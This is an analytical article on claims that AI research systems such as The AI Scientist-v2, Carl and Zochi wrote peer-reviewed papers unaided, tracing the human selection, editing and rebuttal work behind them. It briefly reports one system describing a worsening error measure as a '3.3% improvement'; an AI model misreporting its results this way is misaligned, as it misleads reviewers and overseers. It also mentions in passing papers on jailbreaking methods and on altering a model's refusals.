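# Human selection and intervention behind claims of fully AI-generated accepted papers

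## What is a "fully AI-generated" paper, and where can people enter the work?

A "fully AI-generated" paper is a research paper for which an AI system did every step: finding the idea, writing the code, running the experiments, analysing the results and writing the manuscript. Since early 2025 several companies have announced such papers, mostly in machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. The companies rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, to support their claims. Their reasoning is that if referees who don't know the author accept the paper, the system can do research to the standard those referees expect.

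The best-known case involves The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In 2025 the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. In its announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company described the papers as "entirely generated end-to-end by AI, without any modifications from humans". In the next paragraph it added that its staff had given the system a broad topic and "picked 3 AI-generated papers to submit", choosing the ones they thought best.

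Both statements can be true. By Sakana AI's account, nobody changed a word of the papers, so there was no *intervention* in the text, where intervention means any human act that changes the text or the course of the work. But there was *selection*, because people chose among the system's outputs and left the chosen ones unchanged. A summary can mislead if it mentions the lack of editing but omits the selection. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* stated that the system wrote its paper "without human involvement", a much stronger claim than Sakana AI had made.

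### How a machine-learning paper gets accepted

The most prestigious places to publish in machine learning are conferences. Authors submit an anonymized manuscript, and several anonymous referees each review and score it. The authors then respond in a rebuttal. This stage matters a lot at ICLR, which set aside two weeks for it in 2025, according to its reviewer guide. During that time, authors could revise the paper and referees could change their recommendations. The next stage is the meta-review. As ICML, another big conference, describes the job, an area chair reads the reviews and discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs are researchers who each oversee a group of submissions. The conference's chairs then make the final decision.

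Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they take shorter and more preliminary work. Sakana AI chose a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which collects negative results (reports of methods that did not work as hoped). Its full papers ran to four pages. ICBINB's published timetable left less than four weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions, with no formal rebuttal. In its *Reviewer Guidelines*, ICBINB told referees that 3 of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, without saying which ones, and let anyone who objected opt out of reviewing those submissions.

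The workshop also had a lower bar than the main ICLR conference. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on the experiment, gives acceptance rates of 70% for the workshop and 32% for the main conference that year. At 70%, three submissions of ordinary quality would yield about two acceptances on average. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told *Scientific American* that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into such a venue.

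Sakana AI's paper also did not reach the last stage of review, so "passed peer review" here means that its scores were high enough. The referees gave it 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The team and the organisers had agreed beforehand to withdraw the AI papers whatever happened, so the organisers wrote no meta-review. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

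Even a complete review is noisy. In 2021 the conference NeurIPS sent roughly a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* paper, reports that of 206 papers one committee accepted, the other accepted 99. A single acceptance is therefore weaker evidence about a paper than one might hope, and weaker still about who or what produced it.

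### What the system does and what people do

An AI research system is a program that calls large language models (AI models that produce text and code) in a set order and passes the output of each step to the next. In The AI Scientist, a model proposes ideas within a field that the user names, then searches a database of published work and drops ideas that others have already explored. The system writes and runs code for an experiment, fixes errors and tries variations, and a model picks the most promising one to build on. The system then turns the results into charts and notes, uses these to fill in a conference template section by section, adds references and scores its own paper with an automated reviewer. A full run takes from several hours to more than fifteen. Sakana AI's first version, from 2024, produced complete manuscripts for about $15 each, though DW reports that independent testers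 likened the results to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline".

The system makes many choices within that sequence, and these count in its favour, since a program that can rank its own experiments is doing part of a researcher's job. The choices and changes that matter to an end-to-end claim (the claim that the system did every step) are those made by people, who can intervene at seven points.

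**Topic and venue.** Someone decides what the system should work on and where to submit the paper. According to *Zochi Publishes a Paper*, the company Intology gave its system Zochi the domain of "novel jailbreaking methods", ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Sakana AI picked ICBINB for its broad theme. The venue was also forgiving, because an idea that fails can still make a good paper there, and the successful submission described a training technique that hadn't helped. Sakana AI replies that science needs places to publish negative results. That seems right, but people still matched the system to the venue.

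**Code, data and prompts.** The 2024 system started from working code that people had written. Version 2 writes its own code, but Yamada and colleagues gave it writing instructions tailored to ICBINB. For one of the three papers, they also supplied a dataset on crop pests and reworded the prompt to steer the system towards practical fields such as agriculture and public health.

**Stopping and continuing runs.** Staff at the Autoscience Institute, the company behind a system called Carl, gave "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages to save computing time. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) relays the assurance that these signals did not influence the specifics of the research. That may be true within a single project, but the signals are still a form of human selection because they determine which projects become manuscripts.

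**Selecting outputs.** Lu and colleagues filtered outputs by hand at each stage, from ideas through experiments to finished manuscripts. They checked for fit with the workshop's theme, code that ran and implemented the idea, and correct formatting.

**Editing text, figures and citations.** Autoscience's staff corrected Carl's references, and Intology's staff made Zochi's figures. How much correction a paper needs depends heavily on the system. In *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark of several systems, CycleResearcher's papers needed the most, including fixes to incomplete references and inconsistent formatting, while The AI Scientist-v2's papers needed only minor fixes to layout and typesetting.

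**Checking code and results.** Sakana AI reviewed the code behind its papers and encouraged the system to repeat the chosen experiments several times. Even when a check doesn't change the manuscript, it can supply judgement that the system lacks. Yamada and colleagues warn that the system's code can contain subtle errors that are hard to catch without a person looking. If a paper fails the check, people either discard it, which is selection, or get it fixed, which is intervention.

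**Answering reviewers.** Intology says its staff wrote Zochi's rebuttal themselves. The AI Scientist cannot write one, but the workshop that reviewed its work had no rebuttal stage.

Little of this human involvement is visible in a finished manuscript. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) ask in their survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, what such systems can do without human judgement and how a reviewer would know. The second question is difficult because a PDF looks the same whether it was the system's only attempt or the best of a hundred.

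### Three claims an acceptance might support

How much human help matters depends on what the acceptance is supposed to prove. The most modest claim is a *possibility claim*, that the system can produce an acceptable paper at least once. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, made this claim in an interview for *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote...* (Buntz, 2025), calling the company's early acceptances "a demonstration that this kind of automated research is possible".

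Human selection among a system's papers doesn't undermine the claim that the system can produce an acceptable one. Lu and colleagues make a good argument for this: without their filtering, the system would have produced the same papers in the same form, along with others, at a higher total cost. Intervention weakens the claim, because the referees then judge something the system did not produce on its own. If a person redrew the figures or persuaded the referees in a rebuttal, we don't know how the raw version would have fared, though tidying a citation matters much less than redirecting an experiment. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) makes the related point that understanding where these systems currently fail requires looking at their unedited output.

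A *reliability claim* is that the system produces acceptable papers at a stated rate. It needs a denominator, the number of ideas, runs or manuscripts from which the submitted papers came. Selection is the main problem for this claim, though it was harmless for the previous one. One acceptance from three submissions is not a success rate of one in three if the three were the best of a larger pool. Leaving out stopped runs and papers dropped after a code check also shrinks the denominator, and these omissions are easier to overlook. Editing raises the rate too, because some papers are accepted that would otherwise have failed. Lu and colleagues don't make a reliability claim, and they write that the system cannot yet meet even workshop standards consistently.

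The *autonomy claim* is that the system produces acceptable papers without relying on human judgement. All seven kinds of help count against it, though not equally. Providing a broad topic weakens the claim only a little, since it leaves nearly every decision to the system. Picking the manuscript weakens it more than it seems to, because a researcher working alone has to be able to tell a good draft from a bad one. Lu and colleagues' argument shows that the winning paper would have existed without the filtering, but not that the system would have selected it for submission.

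There is limited evidence that the system could have made this selection itself. Yamada and colleagues report that their automated reviewer, set to the standards of a top conference, rated all three submissions below the bar. After they adjusted its instructions for a workshop, it rated one paper above the bar, the same one the human referees favoured. This is mildly encouraging, but the test covered only three papers, which people had already picked, and people adjusted the reviewer's instructions.

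*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for chemistry, proposes measuring autonomy and reliability separately. It measures autonomy by the rate of mandatory human intervention, which is the number of points at which a person must step in divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. It measures reliability by the share of attempts in which the system completes its intended loop. If completing the loop means producing a paper good enough to accept, a system that runs without intervention and succeeds once in fifty attempts scores 0% on the first measure and 2% on the second. A system whose staff approve every decision might score 100% and 60%. Either system could be behind an announcement that reports only an acceptance.

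Published scales of autonomy are stricter than the announcements. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) classes both versions of The AI Scientist as "human-verified, AI-executed", meaning that the system does much of the work and people decide whether to accept the result. Such levels measure human intervention, not scientific merit, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out about its own scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its model Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of Anthropic's AI research that the company had measured.

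One might object that this holds machines to a standard no human researcher meets. Supervisors hand students their topics, tell them which experiments to abandon and rewrite their drafts, and nobody calls the resulting papers fake. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), an account of AI agents running studies with human participants, notes that work by people typically goes through internal review, comments from co-authors and revision before submission.

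The objection works if the question is whether the paper is any good, since a sound result stays sound whoever fixed the citations. It doesn't help with autonomy, because a paper written with a supervisor is evidence of what the student and supervisor can do together, not of whether the student can work alone. The makers of these systems want the stronger conclusion, that the system can work alone, for a practical reason. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience is aiming for full autonomy so that it can run perhaps hundreds of thousands of automated researchers at once, and that it sometimes already produces more papers than its staff can read. A supervisor can look after a handful of students, but nobody can pick the best drafts and check the code for a hundred thousand automated researchers, so the help that is easiest to excuse in a single paper would be missing at that scale.

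## How were the AI Scientist's three workshop submissions chosen?

The workshop experiment with The AI Scientist-v2 has the fullest public record of any end-to-end claim, because the team eventually published how many ideas, experiments and manuscripts its three submissions were drawn from. The team submitted only to the ICBINB workshop, with the consent of its organisers and of ICLR's leadership, and the University of British Columbia's research ethics board approved the study. Sakana AI said it settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening the referees, who had 43 submissions to review. The cap meant that someone had to choose which papers to submit, however many good ones the system produced.

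The successful paper, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*, deals with neural networks' known tendency to fail when familiar parts appear in new combinations. The system tried adding a training penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation of its input from one step to the next. On made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The referees' scores of 6, 7 and 6 put the paper in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers, one about mislabelled training data and one about detecting crop pests, fell below the threshold, and the team withdrew all three as agreed.

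Two of the successful paper's three referees let the team publish their reviews, and one review carries much more weight than the other. One referee gave a 7, was fairly confident, and asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work. The other gave a 6 and wrote two short paragraphs, praising the paper's fit with the workshop's theme. This referee chose a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. DW quotes Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, as saying that not all scientists regard a paper accepted at such a workshop as actually peer-reviewed.

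### From 161 ideas to three papers

Lu and colleagues give the counts in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. An experiment here means one attempt to carry out an idea, and a write-up means one complete manuscript generated from experimental results.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above threshold |
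| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below threshold |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 above threshold |

For each paper, people selected one idea, one experiment and one write-up. They narrowed the field most at the start, choosing two of the 25 ideas in core machine learning and one of the 136 ideas for practical applications. They left the other 158 untested, so nobody knows what those would have produced. This saved a lot of computing. The three chosen ideas got ten experiments each on average, and at that rate testing all 161 would have taken about 1,600 runs, each of which could take 15 hours or more. Lu and colleagues argue that the same papers would have existed without the filtering, but with this extra computing. The 161 ideas probably also overlap, since the team reports that the system often proposes very similar ideas in different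 runs.

The experiments were repeated attempts at the same three ideas. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in their April technical report that they ran the full pipeline several times per idea, each time with a different random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices), so the same idea could lead to different code and results. Within a run, the system makes its own choices, and under the report's settings it can try up to 57 versions of the code over four stages. But people chose among the 30 experiments in the table.

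The 37 write-ups came from at most 20 distinct experiments. The compositional regularization idea had 24 write-ups but only eight experiments, so some of those manuscripts must describe the same results in different words. The seven write-ups on label noise came from at most six experiments, and the six on pest detection came from at most six of the sixteen that the system ran. If the team wrote up only the experiment it had already chosen for each paper, all 37 write-ups came from just three experiments.

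A bug in an experiment's code would spoil every manuscript based on that experiment, and a clean result would improve them all. The 37 manuscripts are also attempts at only three hypotheses. So neither one in 37 nor one in three is the system's success rate. Nobody sent the other 34 manuscripts to referees, and some of them might have passed too.

In April 2025 Yamada and colleagues described the process as producing one manuscript per seed, which would give eight manuscripts for eight runs, not 24. The team may have generated extra write-ups from the most promising runs, but neither account explains the difference. The same report compares the selection to a professor deciding which of many students' work is ready to submit. That comparison fits the choice among ideas, but selecting the compositional regularization paper was more like choosing among two dozen drafts of one student's project.

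The paper that passed also had by far the most drafts to choose from. Having more drafts may have helped, or the team may have kept generating drafts because the results already looked good. The counts from only three papers are consistent with either explanation.

### What the three filters removed

The supplement describes three rounds of human filtering, starting with the ideas. Team members checked whether each idea fitted the workshop's call for papers and whether current language models could realistically carry it out. The check on fit probably helped, since one referee singled out the paper's fit with the theme. The feasibility check compensated for the system's tendency, reported by Lu and colleagues, to propose creative ideas that are too hard for it to implement correctly. Having watched it work, they also think it lacks the "strategic judgment" needed to decide which research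 directions deserve priority. Choosing three ideas out of 161 is that kind of decision, so this round of filtering matters a great deal in assessing the autonomy claim.

The people choosing among ideas at this point couldn't see how the research would turn out. The original proposal for the successful paper predicted that the penalty would improve the network's performance. It planned tests on two established benchmarks, one for machine translation and one for turning questions into database queries, but the finished paper reported only the made-up arithmetic problems. So nobody could have picked the idea for its negative result, which suited a workshop about negative results. When people later chose among the experiments and manuscripts, they could see the results.

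In the next round, the team rejected experiments if the code produced errors, if the design did not faithfully reflect the hypothesis, or if there was no successful result in the first two stages. In those stages, the system gets a basic version running and then tunes its settings. A program can detect crashes and missing results, and The AI Scientist already labels failed code. Checking whether an experiment tests the stated hypothesis is much harder to automate, since someone has to understand both the idea and the code. The team's check still missed a problem in the successful paper. They found that much of its test data also appeared in its training data.

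In the last round, people checked the papers for presentation problems, such as question marks in place of citations, file paths in place of figures, unclear legends, figures repeated in the main text and appendix, and papers over the four-page limit. The system had safeguards against most of these defects. It ran a program that flags typesetting errors, used a vision model to inspect the figures, and had instructions to remove duplicate figures and keep to the page limit. The defects that people removed had remained despite these safeguards.

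Most of these faults are weak evidence about scientific ability, and a simple script could catch several of them. They would still have hurt a submission, because a referee who finds a file path where the main chart should be is unlikely to read the rest charitably.

Taken literally, all of these are pass-or-fail tests, which don't explain why exactly one manuscript was chosen for each paper. Any number of 24 manuscripts could pass a check for broken citations and missing figures, so it would be a strange coincidence if exactly one passed for all three papers. Someone must also have compared the manuscripts that passed. Yamada and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they submitted the single best manuscript for each idea, after "a careful inspection of its overall coherence and scientific quality".

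That is a judgement of scientific merit by machine learning researchers. In the main text of the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues list only three selection criteria: fit with the topic, code that works and implements the idea, and correct formatting. But they also write that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage", which implies a ranking. A reader who saw only the list of criteria would think that people had just removed broken papers, when they had also picked the best of the working ones.

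The team could instead have used its automated reviewer to rank the 24 write-ups and submitted the top-ranked one. An acceptance would then have been much stronger evidence for the autonomy claim, because the system would have made the final selection itself.

### What people supplied besides selection

People also shaped the work before the system began, mainly through the instructions they gave it. The prompt for generating ideas included the workshop's description of its theme, taken from its website. The prompt for writing the manuscript named ICBINB and described its interest in "real-world pitfalls, challenges, and negative or inconclusive results in deep learning". Its section-by-section instructions called for a catchy title of no more than two lines, a one-paragraph abstract explaining why the problem matters in practice, and at most four figures in the main text.

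Giving the system the workshop's theme seems harmless, since a human author would read the call for papers too. The detailed advice on writing may have mattered more. Lu and colleagues report that the system tends to be overly optimistic about its results. A paper by the older version of The AI Scientist described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". Such a claim would count against a submission to ICBINB, a workshop devoted to things that didn't work. The prompt for ICBINB instructed the system to present its results truthfully and said that negative findings were valid contributions there. Nobody has published a paper the system wrote about the same experiments without this advice, so the advice's effect is unknown.

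The team steered the pest detection paper more than the other two. ICBINB was encouraging work on real-world applications that year, and the team wanted one of its three papers to fit that theme. Real-world data often needs preparation by hand, so the team picked several datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts public data, including one on crop pests and one of chest X-rays. The team also reworded the prompt to favour applied fields, went through the 136 resulting ideas, and chose one that suited the pest data.

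People chose the field and a shortlist of datasets before the system proposed anything, and they also matched ideas to datasets. Researchers more often start with a question and then look for data that could answer it. The help with data did not contribute to the acceptance, because the system generated its own arithmetic problems for the accepted paper.

The repeated experiments that Sakana AI "encouraged" are harder to classify. Repetition shows whether a result was a fluke, and referees like to see it. In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues describe an automatic step at the end of each stage, in which the system reruns its best experiment several times and reports the average and the spread. "Encouraged" could refer to this step, which is part of the system's design, or it could mean that someone looked at the chosen experiments and asked for more runs, which would be an intervention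 because it changed the evidence in the papers.

In their *Nature* paper's contributions statement, Lu and colleagues credit three of the eight authors, Yutaro Yamada, Robert Lange and Shengran Hu, with reading and validating "many AI-generated papers to select submissions" and with checking the code behind them. They also credit Lange with tailoring the paper-generation pipeline to the workshop, and two more authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, with evaluating the submissions. Five of the eight therefore helped judge the system's output. Lu and colleagues don't say how many hours this took, but Yamada called verifying AI outputs "time-intensive" in *The AI Scientist-v2*, the abstract of a talk at ICLR 2025.

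In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues maintain that none of this was intervention. They class the choice of ideas, the repeated runs and the choice of manuscripts as "high-level experimental setup and process management", and they stress that no human edited the code, results, figures or text of the chosen papers. This description seems mostly right for the compositional regularization paper. People picked it and wrote instructions suited to the venue, but there is no evidence in the record that anyone steered the research after it began, unless repeating the experiments counts as steering. For the pest detection paper, the description understates the human role, because people chose the field and the data, which determine much of what a study will be.

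### What the team disclosed, and when

Details of the selection came out in three stages over about a year. In its March 2025 announcement, Sakana AI mentioned only the broad topic and the selection of the top three papers for quality and diversity. It did not say how many papers these were chosen from, and it left out the earlier selection of ideas and experiments, so a reader would assume there was only one round of selection, among finished papers.

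The technical report followed in April. Yamada and colleagues now explained that people had chosen three ideas, run each one several times and picked the best manuscript for each. They also said they were testing only whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it could do so.

However, the technical report did not give the full counts. It gave only approximate numbers of ideas, "around twenty" in core machine learning and "roughly twenty" for practical applications, and no figures for experiments or manuscripts. It also stated that once the topic was chosen, the whole workflow ran "without any human intervention or editing". This was true within a single run, but the report mentioned only in its next part that people had chosen between runs.

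*Nature* received the paper in July 2025 and published it on 25 March 2026, with a supplement that gives the exact counts. The 25 ideas in core machine learning roughly match the earlier figure of "around twenty", but the 136 ideas for practical applications are nearly seven times that figure. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. There may be an innocent reason, such as the team using the altered prompt more than once and counting only one batch in April. But anyone who relied on the earlier report would have thought the pest detection idea was chosen from about twenty ideas, when it was chosen from 136.

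The later account, in *Nature*, is less helpful for identifying the models that produced the three papers. Its methods section describes a system that writes code with Claude Sonnet 4 and generates ideas with OpenAI's o3, both released after the team had announced the workshop result. The technical report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and GPT-4o for feedback, which fit the date of the experiment. Readers need both documents to learn what produced the papers and how people chose them.

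The publicity around the *Nature* paper left out the new details. Sakana AI said in 2026 that it had submitted "unedited, fully AI-generated papers" and mentioned neither the filtering nor the counts. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) said that the researchers submitted "the entirely AI-generated scientific paper" to the workshop and that it passed, as if there had been only one. Scientific American reported that the team had submitted three papers and that one was accepted, but it didn't mention the other 34 manuscripts, which are disclosed in the supplement.

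Even so, the team deserves a good deal of credit for publishing the prompts, the criteria for each filter, examples of the failures it removed, the system's code and its own critical reviews of all three papers, including the two that failed. Every count in this reconstruction comes from the team, and no other group behind such a claim has released a comparable set. Lu and colleagues point out that Carl and Zochi, the systems behind two rival claims, are not openly available, which makes it hard to judge how often people intervened.

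The counts are of limited use because they don't distinguish outputs that failed a filter from those that passed but were rejected for a better one. If 20 of the 24 write-ups on compositional regularization had broken figures or citations, the system was unreliable and people had to find one that worked. But if 20 were fit to submit, people were only choosing a favourite, and a manuscript picked at random might have done nearly as well.

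## What did people do for the papers credited to Carl and Zochi?

Autoscience and Intology, the companies behind Carl and Zochi, have disclosed more about human intervention than about selection. They list things their staff wrote, drew and corrected, but neither gives the number of projects from which its submitted papers came. By contrast, Lu and colleagues on the AI Scientist team counted their ideas, experiments and manuscripts, and reported that nobody edited the chosen papers.

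### Carl's first papers

Autoscience submitted four of Carl's papers to workshops at ICLR 2025, and the workshops accepted three. The referees for Carl's papers, unlike ICBINB's, had no warning about AI papers, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). In that respect Carl's papers got a better test, since referees looking for AI papers might score any submission differently.

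AI News reported "minimal human involvement" in the papers, but it also listed many tasks that staff did. They gave the "continue" and "stop" signals, corrected the references and formatting, and copied text by hand between AI models, because Carl relied on some newer models that other programs could not yet call directly. For Carl's debut paper, they also helped write the related-work section, which explains how a study differs from earlier ones, and polished the language. Autoscience says that updates to Carl made this writing help unnecessary for the later submissions.

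The copying hardly matters if staff pasted in whatever the model returned, since a short script could do that, but it matters more if someone asked a model several times and kept the best answer. AI News doesn't report whether anyone did this.

The human work on references is harder to dismiss. AI News credits Carl with citing academic work accurately, yet the same article describes correct citation as a manual step. Such a step can remove errors like one that Sakana AI found in the output of its own system, The AI Scientist. The system had credited the LSTM, a famous type of neural network, to a 2016 author instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who published it in 1997. Sakana AI's staff made no corrections, so the referees could have noticed the mistake, whereas Carl's referees saw references that a person had already corrected.

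Helping with the related-work section is a bigger intervention, because writing that section requires knowing which earlier studies matter and what the new one adds. Referees also rely on it when they judge whether an idea is new. Carl's debut paper therefore doesn't support a claim of end-to-end automation, even if Carl did all of the experiments.

Autoscience's staff also reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments and searched for earlier publications of the same ideas. Researchers from universities including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley then checked the work at a hackathon. These are sensible checks for a company releasing research, but they involve a good deal of human judgement, and The AI Scientist has to do one of them, the search for earlier work, for itself. AI News doesn't report whether any of Carl's papers failed these checks, or what the staff did if one failed.

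It is also not known how many projects Carl started. The company's four submissions could have come from five projects or from several hundred. The "stop" signals suggest that some projects never became papers. In April 2025 the founder, Eliot Cowan, described a surplus of unread papers to Buntz, but that surplus may not have existed when the company chose the four.

### Carl's full-length paper

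Autoscience announced a stronger result that April, when an ICLR workshop accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* is about how early a chatbot's refusal to answer can be detected. It describes a simple classifier that predicted refusals from the model's internal activity at the start of its reply, with 93.1% accuracy on examples not used in training. Altering that activity could change whether the model refused. Buntz reports that the paper needed only minor human edits, to citations and formatting.

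This paper is the best evidence for the claim that Carl works end to end. No one is reported to have written its sentences, and it presents a method that worked. But the statement about minor edits covers only the text. It leaves open whether staff again stopped some runs, checked the code, or chose this paper over others. They may well have, given their practice with the earlier papers.

The paper also built on an idea from Carl's earlier submissions, and Buntz doesn't say who decided to return to it. It may have been Carl, since Cowan says the company feeds the results of its studies back into the collection of papers that the system draws on. If the staff decided, they made the same kind of strategic choice as Sakana AI's team did when it cut 161 ideas to three. Cowan told Buntz that language models struggle with long-term planning, that people are better at it, and that combining people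 and models looked like the first step towards meaningful progress.

### Zochi's workshop papers

Intology bases its claims about Zochi on two sets of papers, and people seem to have done more for the earlier set. ICLR 2025 workshops accepted two Zochi papers, one of them an early version of the paper that later went to ACL, the leading conference on natural language processing.

The other paper, *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2025), presents a way to teach a language model several skills while adjusting very little of it. With this method, a small open model scored 93.94% on a test of following instructions, against 86.30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The only listed author is Andy Zhou of Intology. In the acknowledgements, Zhou credits Zochi with the hypothesis, the experiments and the writing, and adds that human experts checked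 the code and results and that people made the final edits and the diagram, which is the paper's only figure. The "final edits" could have been anything from a few commas to several rewritten paragraphs.

A forum post, *AI-authored papers*, called the same paper "entirely authored by AI", which doesn't fit with Zhou's acknowledgements. A LessWrong post, *An "AI researcher" has written a paper on optimizing AI architecture*, said instead that people had given Zochi feedback while it worked and had edited the result. It warned that this made a comparison with Sakana AI's unedited papers unfair.

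Feedback during the work would matter more than a diagram, because it can change what a study tests. Zhou's acknowledgements don't mention any feedback, and the LessWrong post gives no details, so it is unclear whether someone approved a plan or redirected an experiment. Intology's announcement of the ACL paper lends the post some support. The company called its current system a substantial advance on the ones behind the workshop papers and said the new system needed people only to prepare the manuscript, which suggests that the older systems needed more help. The workshop papers are probably best treated as joint work by Zochi and Intology's staff, in unknown proportions.

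### How independent was the ACL paper?

The ACL acceptance is a much bigger achievement than any of the workshop acceptances. Intology says ACL's acceptance rate was 21.3% the previous year and the paper's final meta-review score of 4 placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions. On that basis, the company called Zochi "the first AI system to independently pass peer review" at a top-ranked conference.

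By Intology's own account, people gave Zochi the general research domain, made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed minor errors in the writing. They reviewed the paper internally several times and verified all the results and code. They also dealt with the referees and wrote the rebuttal without Zochi.

If that account is complete, "independently" reasonably describes the middle of the project. Zochi chose a direction within the domain, devised a method, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, which is most of what people mean by doing research, even if humans fixed the typos.

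But Intology applied the word to passing peer review, and its staff did some of their most important work during that process. In a rebuttal, authors may have to defend a choice of method, concede a flaw or supply a missing result, and they need to understand the paper well to do it. There is fairly good evidence that Zochi did most of the work on a paper that met ACL's standard, but it doesn't show that Zochi could have got the paper through ACL's review alone.

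Intology's announcement gives the final meta-review score but not the referees' initial scores, which would largely settle how much the staff's rebuttal mattered. The rebuttal could have decided the outcome if those scores were borderline, but it may have made little difference if they were already high.

Other developers have described a similar amount of checking and editing in more modest terms. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted a paper made with the system of that name after people had thoroughly verified the work and edited the manuscript. It emphasises that the accepted paper was "produced by human researchers using The Agentic Scientist as a tool". That system automated only parts of a project to extend an existing training method, whereas Intology says that Zochi found its own direction. Intology can therefore fairly claim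 more autonomy for Zochi, but "independently" is still an overstatement.

### What Intology has not disclosed

Intology says that it submitted "only a single paper" to avoid burdening reviewers and because it considered this contribution valuable enough to publish. This explanation implies that people compared the paper with some standard, and perhaps with other papers that fell short of it. Intology also says that Zochi can usually test a method in hours and finish a paper in days. At that speed, the company could have produced dozens of papers in a few months and submitted the best one, or it could have produced very few. The announcement doesn't include the number. Subject to the caveats about editing and the rebuttal, the ACL result is evidence that Zochi can produce an acceptable paper, but one acceptance from one submission doesn't show how reliably it can do so.

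Intology says that Zochi considerably improved on the preliminary version's design and ran more thorough experiments for the ACL submission. It doesn't say who decided to develop this paper further, whether anyone showed Zochi the workshop referees' comments, or whether those comments arrived before the ACL submission. If they arrived in time, human experts may have pointed out the weaknesses that Zochi then fixed. Even without the comments, the company would have learned from an acceptance which idea referees liked. If the comments came too late, they could still have helped the staff prepare their rebuttal.

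Intology presents the research domain, three words about jailbreaking, as the only thing people supplied. A set of expert reviews would be a much richer input. Human researchers routinely use referees' comments to turn workshop papers into conference papers, and a system that could use criticism to improve its own work would deserve credit for it.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps by running Zochi themselves. According to *Zochi (Intology)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, the public code and technical report cover only an earlier version. The entry rates Zochi 3 out of 3 for autonomy because autonomous discovery is the "stated design target". That score reflects what the company hopes to build, so it isn't evidence of how little help the ACL paper needed.

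### Which system was first?

All three companies claim a first, and the claims don't strictly contradict each other. Sakana AI claims the first *fully* AI-generated paper to pass the same review as human work, Autoscience claims the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research, and Intology claims the first AI system to pass review at a top-ranked main conference. Carl's papers were probably accepted before The AI Scientist's, since AI News reported Carl's acceptances on 3 March 2025, two days before ICBINB was due to notify its authors. Sakana AI treats the two efforts as concurrent and argues that Carl's papers don't count as the same kind of result.

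Sakana AI argues, in part, that people had to write Carl's related-work section, polish the language and edit the citations and formatting. This is largely fair for the debut paper, although AI News says staff helped with the section and didn't write all of it. The criticism is too broad for the later submissions, for which Autoscience reports no such help with the writing. Sakana AI doesn't mention the "stop" signals, but the two companies hardly differ there, because Sakana AI's staff also decided which work went forward.

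Sakana AI also says that Carl's papers went to an easier track, called Tiny Papers, which aims to be inclusive. Autoscience says that it submitted to standard ICLR workshops. Both can be right, because ICLR had no general venue for tiny papers in 2025 and asked each workshop to run its own track for tiny or short papers, with criteria that could vary. One workshop described its *Tiny Papers Track* as an approachable way in for beginners and a place for intermediate results. Another workshop's *call for papers* invited tiny papers of up to two pages on work in progress. Neither workshop is known to have accepted Carl's papers, but these examples make Sakana AI's description plausible. The objection is weaker for Carl's full-length paper, which Autoscience announced the following month.

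Autoscience's argument from acceptance rates, three out of four for Carl against one out of three for The AI Scientist, is weak. If the four acceptances had been distributed at random among the seven papers, Carl's papers would have received at least three of them 37% of the time. The papers also went to different venues and had different amounts of editing. Sakana AI gives acceptance rates of 60–70% for such workshops, so four ordinary submissions would average between two and three acceptances. Carl's record is what one would expect from papers of about average quality, and people had chosen which papers to send.

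The companies disagree most substantially about what counts as passing peer review. Autoscience points out that Carl's papers went through meta-review, which The AI Scientist's paper did not. Sakana AI replies that, according to Autoscience's own technical report, Carl's referees recommended rejection on average and the organisers accepted the papers anyway. Sakana AI is a competitor, but it cites Autoscience's report and the reviews Autoscience published for two of the papers. Buntz reports no answer from Autoscience on this point.

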